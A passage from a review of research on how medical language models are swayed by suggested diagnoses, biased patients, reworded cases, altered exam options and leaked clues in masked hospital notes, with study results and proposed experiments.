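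| "Your hospital has been using X for the past 10 years." | Status quo |
| A sentence about herbal remedies for X being common in the patient's culture | Cultural |

GPT-4 scored 72.7% on the original questions and lost an average of 5.1 points across the seven versions. GPT-3.5 started at 49.7% and lost 17.8 points, and Llama 2 70B lost 20.1. The sentence about colleagues lowered scores the most, by an average of 24.9 points across the six models, followed by the sentence about what doctors usually diagnose, at 18.2 points.

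Those two sentences report the judgment of many doctors, so they would be good evidence if they were true, and relying on them would be a reasonable response to false information. The sentence about a recent patient gives a model no such reason to change its answer, because that patient has almost no bearing on the current one, yet it lowered the models' scores by 12.9 points.

The suggested answer in BiasMedQA is always wrong, so the test can't show how much models should trust such sentences. A model scores best by ignoring every suggestion, but a doctor who ignored every colleague would make more mistakes. A version with some correct suggestions would show whether models can tell them from incorrect ones.

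In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned the same 1,273 questions into conversations. GPT-4o-Mini played a patient who believed one of the wrong answers, emphasized the symptoms that fit it and downplayed the rest. After three rounds, the model being tested chose from the four options.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral patient | Accuracy, biased patient | Errors matching the patient's belief |
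|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 46.7% |

If the model picked among the three wrong options at random, a third of its errors would match the patient's belief. But Zuo and colleagues chose the most plausible wrong answer as that belief, so the model would pick it in more than a third of its errors even if the patient hadn't mentioned it.

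GPT-3.5 would not have given the patient's wrong answer as often if the patient hadn't suggested it. It gave that answer in about 61% of all conversations (it made errors in 75%, and 81.0% of those errors matched the patient's answer). With a neutral patient it made errors in only 36%, so the patient's belief added at least 25 percentage points, even if all of those errors were the same wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the patient's answer in about 16% of conversations and made errors in 27% with a neutral patient, so it might have chosen that answer just as often without the suggestion. Its 7-point loss of accuracy is better evidence that the patient influenced it.

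The simulated patients were also unusually stubborn, and Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the effect in ordinary consultations. The experiment did not hold the facts entirely fixed either, since the models learned about the case only through what the patient chose to stress.

The large effects in the more recent experiments may overstate what happens when current models reason before they answer. Zeng and Zhang turned off Qwen3-8B's visible reasoning, and Nadkarni and Omar turned off reasoning in all their models to keep conditions the same. The biased patient lowered the accuracy of o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, only from 87.2% to 85.1%.

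### Treatments as signs of illness

Treatments in a record can mislead a model much as diagnoses do. Lyu and colleagues tested this with their transformer, which simulates possible futures for intensive care patients. They added treatment orders to real records and compared the simulated futures with those of the same patients when none of the tested treatments was allowed.

For patients with high potassium, the researchers inserted either insulin, which lowers potassium, or potassium chloride, which raises it. In the simulations, insulin increased the chance that the next reading within four hours would be below 5.5 mmol/L by 1.8 percentage points. Potassium chloride should have reduced that chance but increased it by 1.3 points. Similarly, insulin improved low blood sugar about as much as sugar did, and turning down the oxygen on a ventilator helped patients with low oxygen about as much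 as turning it up.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to confounding by indication, where a treatment is statistically linked to the reason doctors gave it. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure, for example, but doctors give it to patients whose pressure is low and not recovering. When the researchers inserted norepinephrine, the model predicted a slightly lower chance of recovery within an hour. Potassium chloride may work the other way around. A doctor who orders it straight after a high potassium reading may have judged that the reading was false, perhaps because the blood sample was damaged, but the record contains the order without that judgment.

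The model didn't treat every drug order as a sign of illness, though. Pantoprazole, a stomach drug that shouldn't affect any of these measurements within hours, changed the forecasts by at most 0.6 points. The model also predicted side effects correctly. Insulin given for high potassium raised the predicted chance of low blood sugar within six hours by 3.1 points, while the other drugs in that test raised it by at most 0.6. Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so the records are less misleading about them.

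Some of the low blood sugar result may come from the scoring. The researchers counted only simulated futures that included a blood sugar measurement, and inserting either treatment made a measurement more likely. This can't explain the oxygen result, because nearly every simulated future included an oxygen reading.

A standard statistical model trained on the same records did even worse, lowering the predicted chance of a normal potassium reading by 11 percentage points after insulin was inserted. The problem therefore seems to lie in what hospital records contain and not only in the transformer. Diagnosis codes have the same weakness because they also record a doctor's conclusion without all the reasons for it. But the effects were small, and Lyu and colleagues inserted treatments rather than diagnoses, so we can't assume a false diagnosis would shift the forecasts in the same way.

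### How much a stated diagnosis should count

Bayes' rule gives the right amount of influence if we know how reliable the source is. A stated diagnosis should multiply the odds of the disease by how much more often the source names it in patients who have it than in those who don't:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{stated} \mid \text{disease})}{\Pr(\text{stated} \mid \text{no disease})}$$

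Suppose the invented patient's symptoms and tests in January give her a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and her doctor has written "pneumonia". If this doctor writes it for 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who don't, the odds rise eightfold to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance, so a model should raise its estimate from 20% to 67%. If the word came from a symptom checker that names pneumonia equally often in both groups, the estimate should stay at 20%.

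This calculation assumes that the doctor had information the model lacks, such as how the patient looked. If the doctor relied only on tests the model already has, the diagnosis adds much less. The made-up estimates in Zeng and Zhang's experiment are therefore especially useful evidence of anchoring, even though the model predicted a treatment and not a diagnosis. In most of the other experiments, it is unclear how much the prediction should have shifted.

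A better experiment would vary the reliability of the source and keep the rest of the record the same. The same diagnosis could come from a specialist who had examined the patient, from the patient's own guess, or from an entry that a later note marks as a mistake. If a model accounts for the source's reliability, its predictions should change a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the last. If they change by similar amounts in all three, the model is responding to the name of the disease.

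Researchers could also insert a false diagnosis code into a real patient's record and compare the change in the model's prediction with the hospital's own data. Suppose that, among patients with normal blood sugar and no diabetes drugs, 30% of those with a single diabetes code get the code again at the next visit, compared with 3% of similar patients who have never had it. Adding a false diabetes code to the record of a patient in the second group should raise the predicted chance of the code at the next visit by about 27 points. If the prediction rose by 70 points, the extra 43 or so would measure how much the model anchors on the code.

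Deleting a correct diagnosis code also tests whether a model relies on recorded diagnoses. If a patient's record still contains insulin and high blood sugar readings, removing the diabetes code should barely change the forecast. If the model then stops predicting diabetes, it was relying on the code rather than the other evidence.

Deleting one entry may not be enough, however, because records repeat information. In one of Lyu and colleagues' patients, the predicted risk of needing a ventilator had jumped within two hours. Leaving out everything recorded in those two hours lowered the predicted risk by 56 percentage points, but leaving out any one of the 39 codes changed it by at most 6 points. A model could likewise seem independent of a diabetes code because the same code appears at five other visits. Researchers would have to delete every copy of the code and any closely related codes,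 while keeping the drugs and test results.

None of the experiments described here inserted a false diagnosis code into a real record or deleted a true one. Making both changes for chronic and acute diseases would test most directly whether a model repeats the record, because a model that carries chronic and acute diagnoses forward equally is copying.

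## Experiments that change the wording but not the clinical facts

Researchers can also use pairs of inputs that differ only in wording to test for shallow associations. Suppose one version of the invented patient's January note says "dyspnea on exertion" and another says she gets out of breath on the stairs. Both describe the same symptom, so a model should give the same diagnosis.

The opposite test changes an important fact and leaves almost all the wording alone. If the patient's creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) goes from 0.9 to 3.1 mg/dL, acute kidney failure should move up the model's list of diagnoses. A model needs to pass both tests, because one that always answers "hypertension" would pass the rewording test perfectly, and one that changes its answers at random would often pass this one.

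Language models have failed both kinds of test, in some cases often. But simple rewording did little or no harm in some experiments, and several of the larger effects came from edits that changed more than the wording.

### One case in three voices

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model write three versions of each of 1,000 cases from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. The clinical version reads like a doctor's summary. In the socioeconomic version, the patient speaks and brings up worries about money and work. In the cultural version, the patient speaks in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the questions.

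The models' average accuracy was 63.5% on the clinical version, 54.6% on the socioeconomic version and 53.1% on the cultural version. Every model did worse on both patient versions, and together the models made 26% more errors on them.

One case describes a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has become rude to customers, mismanages his money and struggles to find words. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a dementia that affects behavior and language. Singh and colleagues list the answers of 11 models. Given the clinical version, eight chose Pick's disease and three chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. Given the cultural version, only two chose Pick's disease, eight chose Lewy body dementia and one chose Huntington's disease.

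The researchers think the models mistook a metaphor for a symptom, because the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". This can't be the whole explanation, because the socioeconomic version produced exactly the same split, and there the man says only that he isn't seeing things. That version also ends with the full original exam text, which rules out hallucinations in ordinary medical language.

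The clinical version may also have made the question easier. The exam text describes a man who is rude to customers and has trouble managing his finances. The clinical version changed this to "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction", terms that medical texts often use for this kind of dementia. A model that links those terms to the disease could answer correctly without working out what the man's behavior means. Singh and colleagues didn't test the models on the original exam text alone, so we can't tell how much of the gap arose because the patient's voice lowered accuracy and how much because the clinical terms raised it.

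Models can learn to rely on writing style. When Zhou and colleagues used formal and casual writing as the shortcut in their reviews, instead of the word "honestly", reversing the pattern cut BERT's accuracy from 60.8% to 41.5%. Medical models might also learn to rely on style, since textbooks and exams describe diseases in clinical language.

### Whether the facts stayed the same

Singh and colleagues used a second language model to check that each retelling contained every fact in the original, and regenerated those that failed. Three physicians then read 300 retellings and found no missing or altered facts. One physician's approval may be weak evidence, because that physician also gave every retelling the top score for realism.

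These checks were for lost facts, but most of the patient versions also added some. Depending on which language model did the counting, 79% to 94% of the patient versions contained at least one clinically relevant addition, such as a home remedy, compared with 23% to 61% of the clinical versions. The additions don't seem to explain the gap in accuracy, which was 9.4 points on the 344 questions where neither patient version had more than one addition and 9.6 points overall. The gap was 6.5 points on the 106 questions where both versions also stated the patient's age in numbers.

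A more serious problem is that the researchers generated the patient versions at a higher randomness setting than the clinical ones (0.90 instead of 0.25). The patient versions could be harder to follow for that reason alone. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that voice is the only cause. Retelling the cases in neutral language at the higher setting would separate the effect of voice from the effect of randomness.

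Larger models were generally more accurate but were not clearly less affected by the voice. The correlation between a model's size and its accuracy loss was −0.06. With only 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. None of the models was close in size to the leading commercial ones.

In one task from *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) asked models to identify the most urgent clinical problem, first from a tidy case and then from a messier account. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max each reversed about 5% of their correct answers, while the small Qwen3-8B reversed 21%. So a large increase in model size may help, even if going from 3 to 24 billion parameters doesn't.

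### Irrelevant details and translation

Subedi (2025), in *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, wrote 52 short cases and made four equivalent versions of each by rewording the complaint, history or examination, or by changing details such as the patient's country. Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o diagnosed every version three times. Across 624 answers each, neither model changed its diagnosis for any case.

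Subedi then added irrelevant details to ten of the cases. A patient might collect vintage teacups, for example, or worry more about missing a yoga class than about chest pain. Gemini changed its diagnosis in four of the ten cases (40%) and ChatGPT in three (30%). Random variation probably doesn't explain these changes, because both models were so consistent in the first test. But with only ten cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 17% to 69% for Gemini and from 11% to 60% for ChatGPT.

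Some of the additions may also have been relevant. One patient compares chest pain to a balloon popping, which could suggest a sudden onset and therefore a different disease. Another has just returned from a trip. A doctor might reasonably consider such details, as with the traveler from Nigeria in the previous section. The detail about teacups is a much clearer test, but Subedi doesn't report which kinds of detail changed the diagnoses.

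Translating a case should change its wording but not its clinical facts. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 180 cases in English and French. Two physicians scored the answers on an 18-point scale that covered the diagnosis and the reasoning. Four models scored only 0.37 to 0.91 points higher in English, and the fifth, OpenAI's o3, showed no overall difference.

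The effect on the diagnosis was even smaller. Only Llama 3.1 405B had a statistically significant gap in its diagnosis scores, with physicians scoring its diagnosis as fully correct 68.1% of the time in English and 63.3% in French. The physicians could see which language they were scoring, so some of the difference in reasoning scores may come from how they judged the writing. For capable models, then, changing all the vocabulary can have little effect on the diagnosis when the structure and content of the case stay the same.

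### Drug use inferred from drinking and smoking

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a shallow association in real hospital text. The researchers gave models the social history sections of notes, mainly from MIMIC-III, and asked them to classify each patient's drug use as current, past or none known. A false positive is an answer of current or past use when the note records neither.

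Without examples in its prompt, Llama 3.1 70B had a false positive rate of 66.2% when the note recorded current or past drinking, and 28.8% when it didn't. For smoking, the rates were 61.1% and 29.8%.

People who drink or smoke are more likely to use drugs, so drinking and smoking could be legitimate evidence in a forecast. But the task here was to report what the note documents, and a model that infers drug use from drinking is making up a medical history. If a hospital stored that answer in the patient's record, another model could later repeat it.

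These figures compare different patients, so Sakib and colleagues also deleted the mentions of alcohol from the notes. The false positive rate fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. If those mentions had caused the whole difference between the two groups, the rate should have fallen to about 29%. The mentions account for roughly 11 points of the 37-point difference.

Some of the rest may come from smoking, which many of these patients' notes also mention, or from the patient's sex. Among patients with a record of drinking, the false positive rate was 71.2% for men and 53.7% for women. The association also varied between models. With three examples in the prompt, Qwen-72B wrongly reported drug use in about 53% of cases whether or not the patient smoked, so smoking doesn't explain its errors. Sakib and colleagues tested several remedies, which reduced the errors without eliminating them.

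### When a changed fact should change the diagnosis

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed the clinical facts instead of the wording. It started from computer-generated patients whose findings fit two diseases almost equally well. A language model then replaced the findings that pointed to the correct disease with ones that pointed to the other, and left the rest of the case unchanged. This gave 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases.

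The table shows what happened after a model got the original case right. The last two columns follow from the accuracy figures Chen and colleagues report.

| Model | Original case right | Kept the old diagnosis | Switched to the right one | Switched to another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29% | 28% |
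| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 46.1% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29% | 27% |

The low accuracy on the original cases isn't very worrying, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose cases with a close rival diagnosis. The failure to switch is more worrying, because the edited findings usually did support the new diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid.

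Some of the models could apparently recognize that diagnosis when shown it. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the edited case pointed to the new disease. Yet when these models had to diagnose the case themselves, they kept the old diagnosis about half the time. Their errors may therefore come less from misinterpreting a finding than from giving it too little weight when the overall case looks familiar.

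Chen and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept the old diagnosis 54.2% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the 32-billion model and 43.3% for the 235-billion one. These results don't fit their argument that larger models are more susceptible because they have learned stronger expectations about common diseases.

Subedi's smaller test also included relevant changes, in nine versions of two cases. The models sometimes gave these changes too much weight. When Subedi added a history of childhood asthma to a case of acute bronchitis, ChatGPT changed its diagnosis to an asthma attack. Gemini changed its diagnosis from a heart attack to back strain after the patient mentioned heavy lifting, although the blood tests still indicated a heart problem.

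However, models don't ignore the evidence altogether. In *MedClarify* (2026), diagnostic accuracy fell when the researchers hid parts of a case, such as the symptoms or laboratory results. Accuracy would have stayed the same if the model had relied only on the general type of story.

### Altered exam questions

Researchers can also test models by changing the answer options in exam questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". They reasoned that a model that had worked out the answer would choose the new option, while a model that matched familiar patterns would choose one of the others.

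| Model, 68 questions | Original | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The drops are large, but people also find such questions harder. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) cites a study in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was the correct answer. Exams often ask for the best option, so someone can know the ideal treatment and still accept the second-best one when it is missing from the list. A 20-point drop therefore doesn't prove pattern matching, though Llama's drop was almost twice that.

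*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports a similar test of newer models on 100 MedQA questions. One version replaced the right option with "none of the other answers is correct". Another removed the patient's case and added an option for not having enough information.

| Model | Original accuracy | Options shuffled | Wrong choice, answer removed | Wrong choice, case removed |
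|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 92% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 98% | 12% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 95% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 6% | 15% |

Shuffling the options hardly affected the results. The newer models also did much better than most of those in the 2025 study when the correct answer was missing from the options, but Afrasyab gave them a hint by stating in the instructions that one option might indicate that the answer wasn't listed or that information was insufficient.

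Some of the choices marked wrong may be defensible. Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check 100 altered questions, and "none" was the right answer in only 68 of them. Afrasyab counted "none" as right in all 100.

Removing the case is a fair test only if the question depends on it. When Afrasyab tried this on MedMCQA, another exam collection, the models chose an ordinary option 86% to 92% of the time. Most of those questions are short and need no case, so it was reasonable for the models to answer them.

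Models can use the answer options to choose correctly without the necessary clinical information. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash saw four options without the question and picked the right one 35.6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, found that GPT-5 answered 37.7% of 175 questions correctly without the medical images that clinicians considered necessary. Its accuracy fell to 20%, the level of guessing, when the researchers also replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones. GPT-5 had evidently been using the original options, perhaps because it had seen the questions during training.

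A model can answer an unaltered question correctly and still reason badly. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) examined how four open models explained their choices on Spain's exam for specialist training. In 38% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, the model had rejected at least one wrong option for a wrong reason. The share was 13% to 19% for the three larger models.

### Whether reasoning models do better

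In Bedi and colleagues' test, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four models lost 26 to 38. This makes sense, because checking each option in turn is a good way to find that none is correct.

The advantage largely disappears when the model has to detect a changed finding. In the *MedEinst* test, DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, kept the old diagnosis about 45% of the time, much like the other models. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-5 had completely ignored the key findings in over 35% of its errors, and more reasoning is of little use when it leaves those findings out.

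Singh and colleagues got a similar result by asking ordinary models to reason step by step. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on the clinical versions and 4.0 points on the patient versions, so the gap between them barely changed. None of the 11 models in that comparison showed a statistically significant reduction in the gap.

Reasoning may also make models more willing to answer when they shouldn't. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions without a proper answer, mostly outside medicine. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that, in these tests, training models to reason reduced their tendency to abstain by an average of 24%.

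### From exam questions to hospital records

The original cases in Singh and colleagues' study average 137 words. An exam writer selected the facts in each case, usually around a single illness, and each question has one correct answer among a few options. A hospital record can be far longer, nobody has sorted its useful facts from the rest, and the next visit usually has many correct diagnoses.

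A model that fails an altered exam question may well have the same weakness with a hospital record, where the decisive finding is harder to spot. But a model could pass and still repeat old diagnoses. Exam cases seldom list the correct diagnosis in the patient's history, so the test can't show how often a model would copy it.

Patients' metaphors are a problem mainly for chatbots that talk to patients, because clinicians and coders write most of a hospital record. Wording in the record varies in more mundane ways. For example, one doctor writes "HTN" and another "hypertension", and the official names of codes change between versions of the ICD.

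Researchers could apply the same paired tests to these differences by replacing abbreviations with full terms, or reordering same-day diagnoses, and checking that the predicted list for the next visit stays the same. They could then change one important laboratory result and check that the list changes. None of the experiments described here did this with complete hospital records. Sakib and colleagues came closest by editing real notes, but they used only the short social history sections and asked about the past instead of the next visit.

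## Tests in which the diagnosis has been removed from the notes

A direct way to test whether a language model can infer a disease is to remove the diagnosis from a patient's notes and ask the model to work it out from the rest. Models often succeed, which is the main evidence against the view that they only repeat what they read. In one study, OpenAI's o1 model identified the disease, or something very close to it, in about two thirds of emergency cases using only the record from triage, the quick first assessment on arrival. But many tests left strong clues to the diagnosis in the notes, even when its name had been deleted.

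### How notes give away the answer

Many of these tests use discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. A summary normally names the final diagnosis. Treatments can also reveal it, as insulin does for diabetes. Medical tests can too, because doctors order many of them to check for a disease they already suspect. For example, an order for a spinal tap suggests that a doctor suspected meningitis, whatever the result.

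Suppose a model has to predict the invented patient's acute kidney injury in January as if she had just arrived, but the researchers have only her discharge summary. They would have to edit it like this:

| Sentence in the summary | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "History of hypertension, diabetes and heart failure." | Keep | Staff knew this on arrival, but predicting these diseases is repetition |
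| "Takes insulin and ibuprofen at home." | Keep | Insulin reveals the diabetes, while ibuprofen is a real risk for the kidneys |
| "Three days of vomiting and very little urine." | Keep | These are symptoms she reported |
| "Her clinic suspected acute kidney injury." | Remove | It names the answer, even if only as a suspicion |
| "Creatinine 3.1 mg/dL, up from 0.9." | Remove | The result came back after she arrived |
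| "Kidney ultrasound showed no blockage." | Remove | Doctors ordered it because they suspected a kidney problem |
| "Began dialysis on day two." | Remove | The treatment reveals the disease |
| "Discharge diagnosis: acute kidney injury." | Remove | This is the answer |

A model that predicts kidney injury from the first three sentences of the notes has inferred it. Predicting diabetes would be little evidence of inference even if researchers deleted the word "diabetes", because the notes would still mention insulin. Researchers could also delete the mentions of insulin and then the blood sugar readings, but eventually they would be deleting the evidence a doctor would use to diagnose diabetes.

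What to remove also depends on the task. If the model has to diagnose the patient after her blood tests, the creatinine result should stay in the notes, because interpreting it is part of the task.

Many filters search only for the name of the diagnosis. In *VeriDx* (2026), a language model checks whether the patient's initial presentation states the final diagnosis, and the researchers delete any phrase that does. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) also counts synonyms, abbreviations and hedged mentions such as "rule out X" as stating the diagnosis. But neither filter would detect the dialysis or the ultrasound.

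### How much deleting the name achieves

In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured this by giving four language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, different versions of the records from the same 1,053 emergency admissions in MIMIC-IV. The models had to pick the main diagnosis from 50 categories, so random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The table gives their average accuracy before and after the researchers deleted diagnosis names.

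| Text the models read | Names left in | Names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Triage record and past history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary written by a language model for a benchmark | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered accuracy by only 4 or 5 points, so the models didn't get most of their correct answers by copying a stated diagnosis. Even with the names deleted, models that saw only the patient's sex and complaint, and so had no list of old diagnoses to repeat, scored about ten times better than guessing.

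The models scored 20 points higher with the discharge history than with the triage record, and deleting the names of diagnoses didn't narrow the gap. Some of the most informative words were symptoms, such as "melena" (black, bloody stools) for bleeding in the gut. A doctor who knows the final diagnosis may mention the symptoms that fit it and leave out the rest.

Patients may also have reported those symptoms when they arrived. MIMIC-IV doesn't include the notes emergency doctors wrote at the time, so the triage version lacks the doctor's first interview with the patient. Hindsight therefore explains at most 20 points of the gap, and possibly much less. The gap also depended on the prompt. With different instructions, one model gained only 7 points from the discharge history.

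Models can use these words to predict diagnoses without much medical reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier that only weighs which words appear in a text. It got 55.1% of the diagnoses right from the discharge histories, about 10 percentage points more than the language models, though it had the advantage of training on almost 22,000 cases from the same hospital. A high score on this kind of text is therefore weak evidence of clinical reasoning.

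The filter for the benchmark summaries rejected 34.6% of them for stating the diagnosis, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) excluded patients whose histories disclosed the diagnosis, but 164 of the remaining 546 histories still described what happened in the emergency department.

Replacing a diagnosis with a marker such as "[masked]" can make the problem worse. When Zhu and colleagues did this to the benchmark summaries, the word classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, because the marker became a clue. Deleting the words instead didn't have this effect.

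### Discharge diagnoses from admission notes

Grundmann, Fast and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of models on edited notes, *CliniBench*. They took about 328,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and kept the sections they considered known at admission, including the complaint, history of the illness, past diagnoses, first physical examination and drugs at admission. They removed the account of the hospital stay, test results, discharge drugs and discharge diagnosis. The models then predicted the patient's discharge codes, shortened to three characters.

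Twelve of the models were generative language models, which wrote lists of 20 diagnoses. The researchers matched these to codes by meaning, so the models didn't have to produce the codes themselves. The other three were encoders, smaller language models that turn a note into a probability for each code. The researchers trained the encoders on MIMIC-IV notes but only prompted the generative models in this table. The scores are percentages for the hospital-wide dataset.

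| Model | Type | Recall@20 | Precision@20 | Main diagnosis in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTronS | Encoder | 30.5 | 22.7 | 80.9 |
| BioMedBERT | Encoder | 30.7 | 19.9 | 78.2 |
| M2-BERT | Encoder | 14.9 | 8.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Generative | 27.2 | 11.1 | 51.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Generative | 26.5 | 10.5 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct | Generative | 23.0 | 10.4 | 52.2 |

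The best encoders were far ahead of the generative models on the main diagnosis but only slightly ahead on recall. Recall here is an average over codes, so a rare disease counts as much as hypertension, and the generative models found more of the rare diseases. The encoders had an advantage because they learned which codes this hospital uses most. Asking Qwen2-72B-Instruct to explain its reasoning first didn't help, and its score for the main diagnosis fell slightly, to 50.2%.

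Open models from 2024 found half of the main diagnoses without any training on the hospital's notes, which is a respectable result. But the notes still listed past diagnoses, so it is unclear how much of this was inference. If a patient with known heart failure comes in because it has worsened, the model can copy the diagnosis from the history. Scoring diagnoses absent from the history separately would show how much copying contributed.

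The notes also kept the section on major procedures, which can include operations from the same stay. A coronary bypass in that section would reveal the patient's heart disease. Zhu and colleagues left this section out of their triage version for the same hospital. Grundmann and colleagues also looked at some of the Qwen2-72B models' worst predictions and often found procedures listed as diagnoses, or passages copied from the note. Because they chose low-scoring cases, we can't tell how common such copying was overall.

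### Diagnoses implied by a drug

In another test, *Leveraging LLMs for Predicting Unknown Diagnoses from Clinical Notes* (Albassam, Cross and Zhai, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a summary of a patient's note and one of the patient's drugs, and asked what the drug was treating. For the blood pressure drug enalapril, the correct answer was hypertension. The model got 66% right on the test data with its best single setting, and 75% with a majority vote over five settings.

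The diagnoses were "unknown" only in that the database didn't link them to the drugs. The doctor who prescribed enalapril presumably knew why, and may have written the reason in the note. The study therefore shows that a model can often recover a diagnosis from a drug and its context, which is useful for filling gaps in a record, but not that the model can detect a disease before the doctor does.

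The scores may also be too high. GPT-3.5 Turbo itself proposed candidate answers for 350 drugs, and a clinical expert reviewed them to produce the dataset's 240 pairs, which all came from just 20 notes. If the expert mostly dropped pairs that the model had got wrong, the test favored the model.

### Rare blood diseases

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for inference. The researchers used 158 unpublished admission records from a hospital in Chengdu, China, covering nine rare blood diseases. They removed the admission, imaging and pathology diagnoses but kept the descriptions of what the scans and tissue samples showed. Seven models each listed the ten most likely diagnoses.

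OpenAI's o1-preview had the correct disease on its list in 70.3% of cases, the highest share, followed by DeepSeek-R1. It also tended to rank the correct disease near the top. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.577, a measure that gives a case 1 point if the correct answer is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. If misses count as zero and $f$ is the share of cases with the correct answer first, the other hits earned at most half a point each:

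$$0.577 \le f + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.703 - f), \quad \text{so} \quad f \ge 0.451$$

The model's first guess was therefore correct at least 45% of the time. This is impressive for diseases most doctors rarely see, and would be very hard to achieve by repeating a stated diagnosis or listing common diseases.

The descriptions still contained strong clues, however. A report of abnormal T cells invading the skin comes close to naming cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, one of the nine diseases. All seven models did poorly on four diseases, including Castleman disease, and the records of patients with these four had fewer diagnostic keywords. The models may match keywords, or they may just have had too little evidence, which would make the diagnosis hard for a doctor too.

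The treating doctors' suspicions may also have shaped the records. Their first diagnosis was correct or in the right direction in 59.5% of cases, and the models tended to succeed on the same patients. Perhaps these cases were easier, or the doctors had already ordered the right tests. The doctors' suspicions can't explain every success, because Yu and colleagues report cases in which the doctors were pursuing the wrong diagnosis and a model found the disease.

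Models performed poorly, however, in *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin and Wu, 2026), which tested them on 145 MIMIC-IV patients with a wider range of rare diseases.

### Predictions from before the diagnostic visit

Researchers can also cut off the record before the diagnosis instead of editing a note. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, did this with Comet, a model they trained on the coded records of 118 million patients. They tested it on 18 diseases, including diseases of the liver, pancreas, bile duct and joints, in patients who were eventually diagnosed with one of them.

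Comet made its last prediction at the start of the visit at which the diagnosis first appeared. Its input included the type of visit, the department and the patient's complaint, but nothing that happened afterwards. Waxler and colleagues chose not to make predictions later in the visit because of the risk of leakage.

The records give only the day of a diagnosis, so the researchers placed diagnosis codes at the start of a visit, before the tests that led to them. A model that had read half of the visit would usually have already seen the diagnosis.

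Removing the diagnosis from the notes doesn't remove every clue to it. If a doctor orders antibody tests for lupus in May and records the diagnosis in July, a model can predict lupus in June from the tests. For most of the diseases, Comet had flagged more than half of the eventual patients by the final prediction, but Waxler and colleagues point out that early flags may reflect a diagnostic workup already under way.

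### Emergency cases before the diagnosis was known

The best evidence that language models can infer a diagnosis comes from real emergency cases in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). The researchers gave o1 and two experienced physicians the records of 79 cases from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where MIMIC's records were collected. They asked for a list of possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing their source. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

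| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
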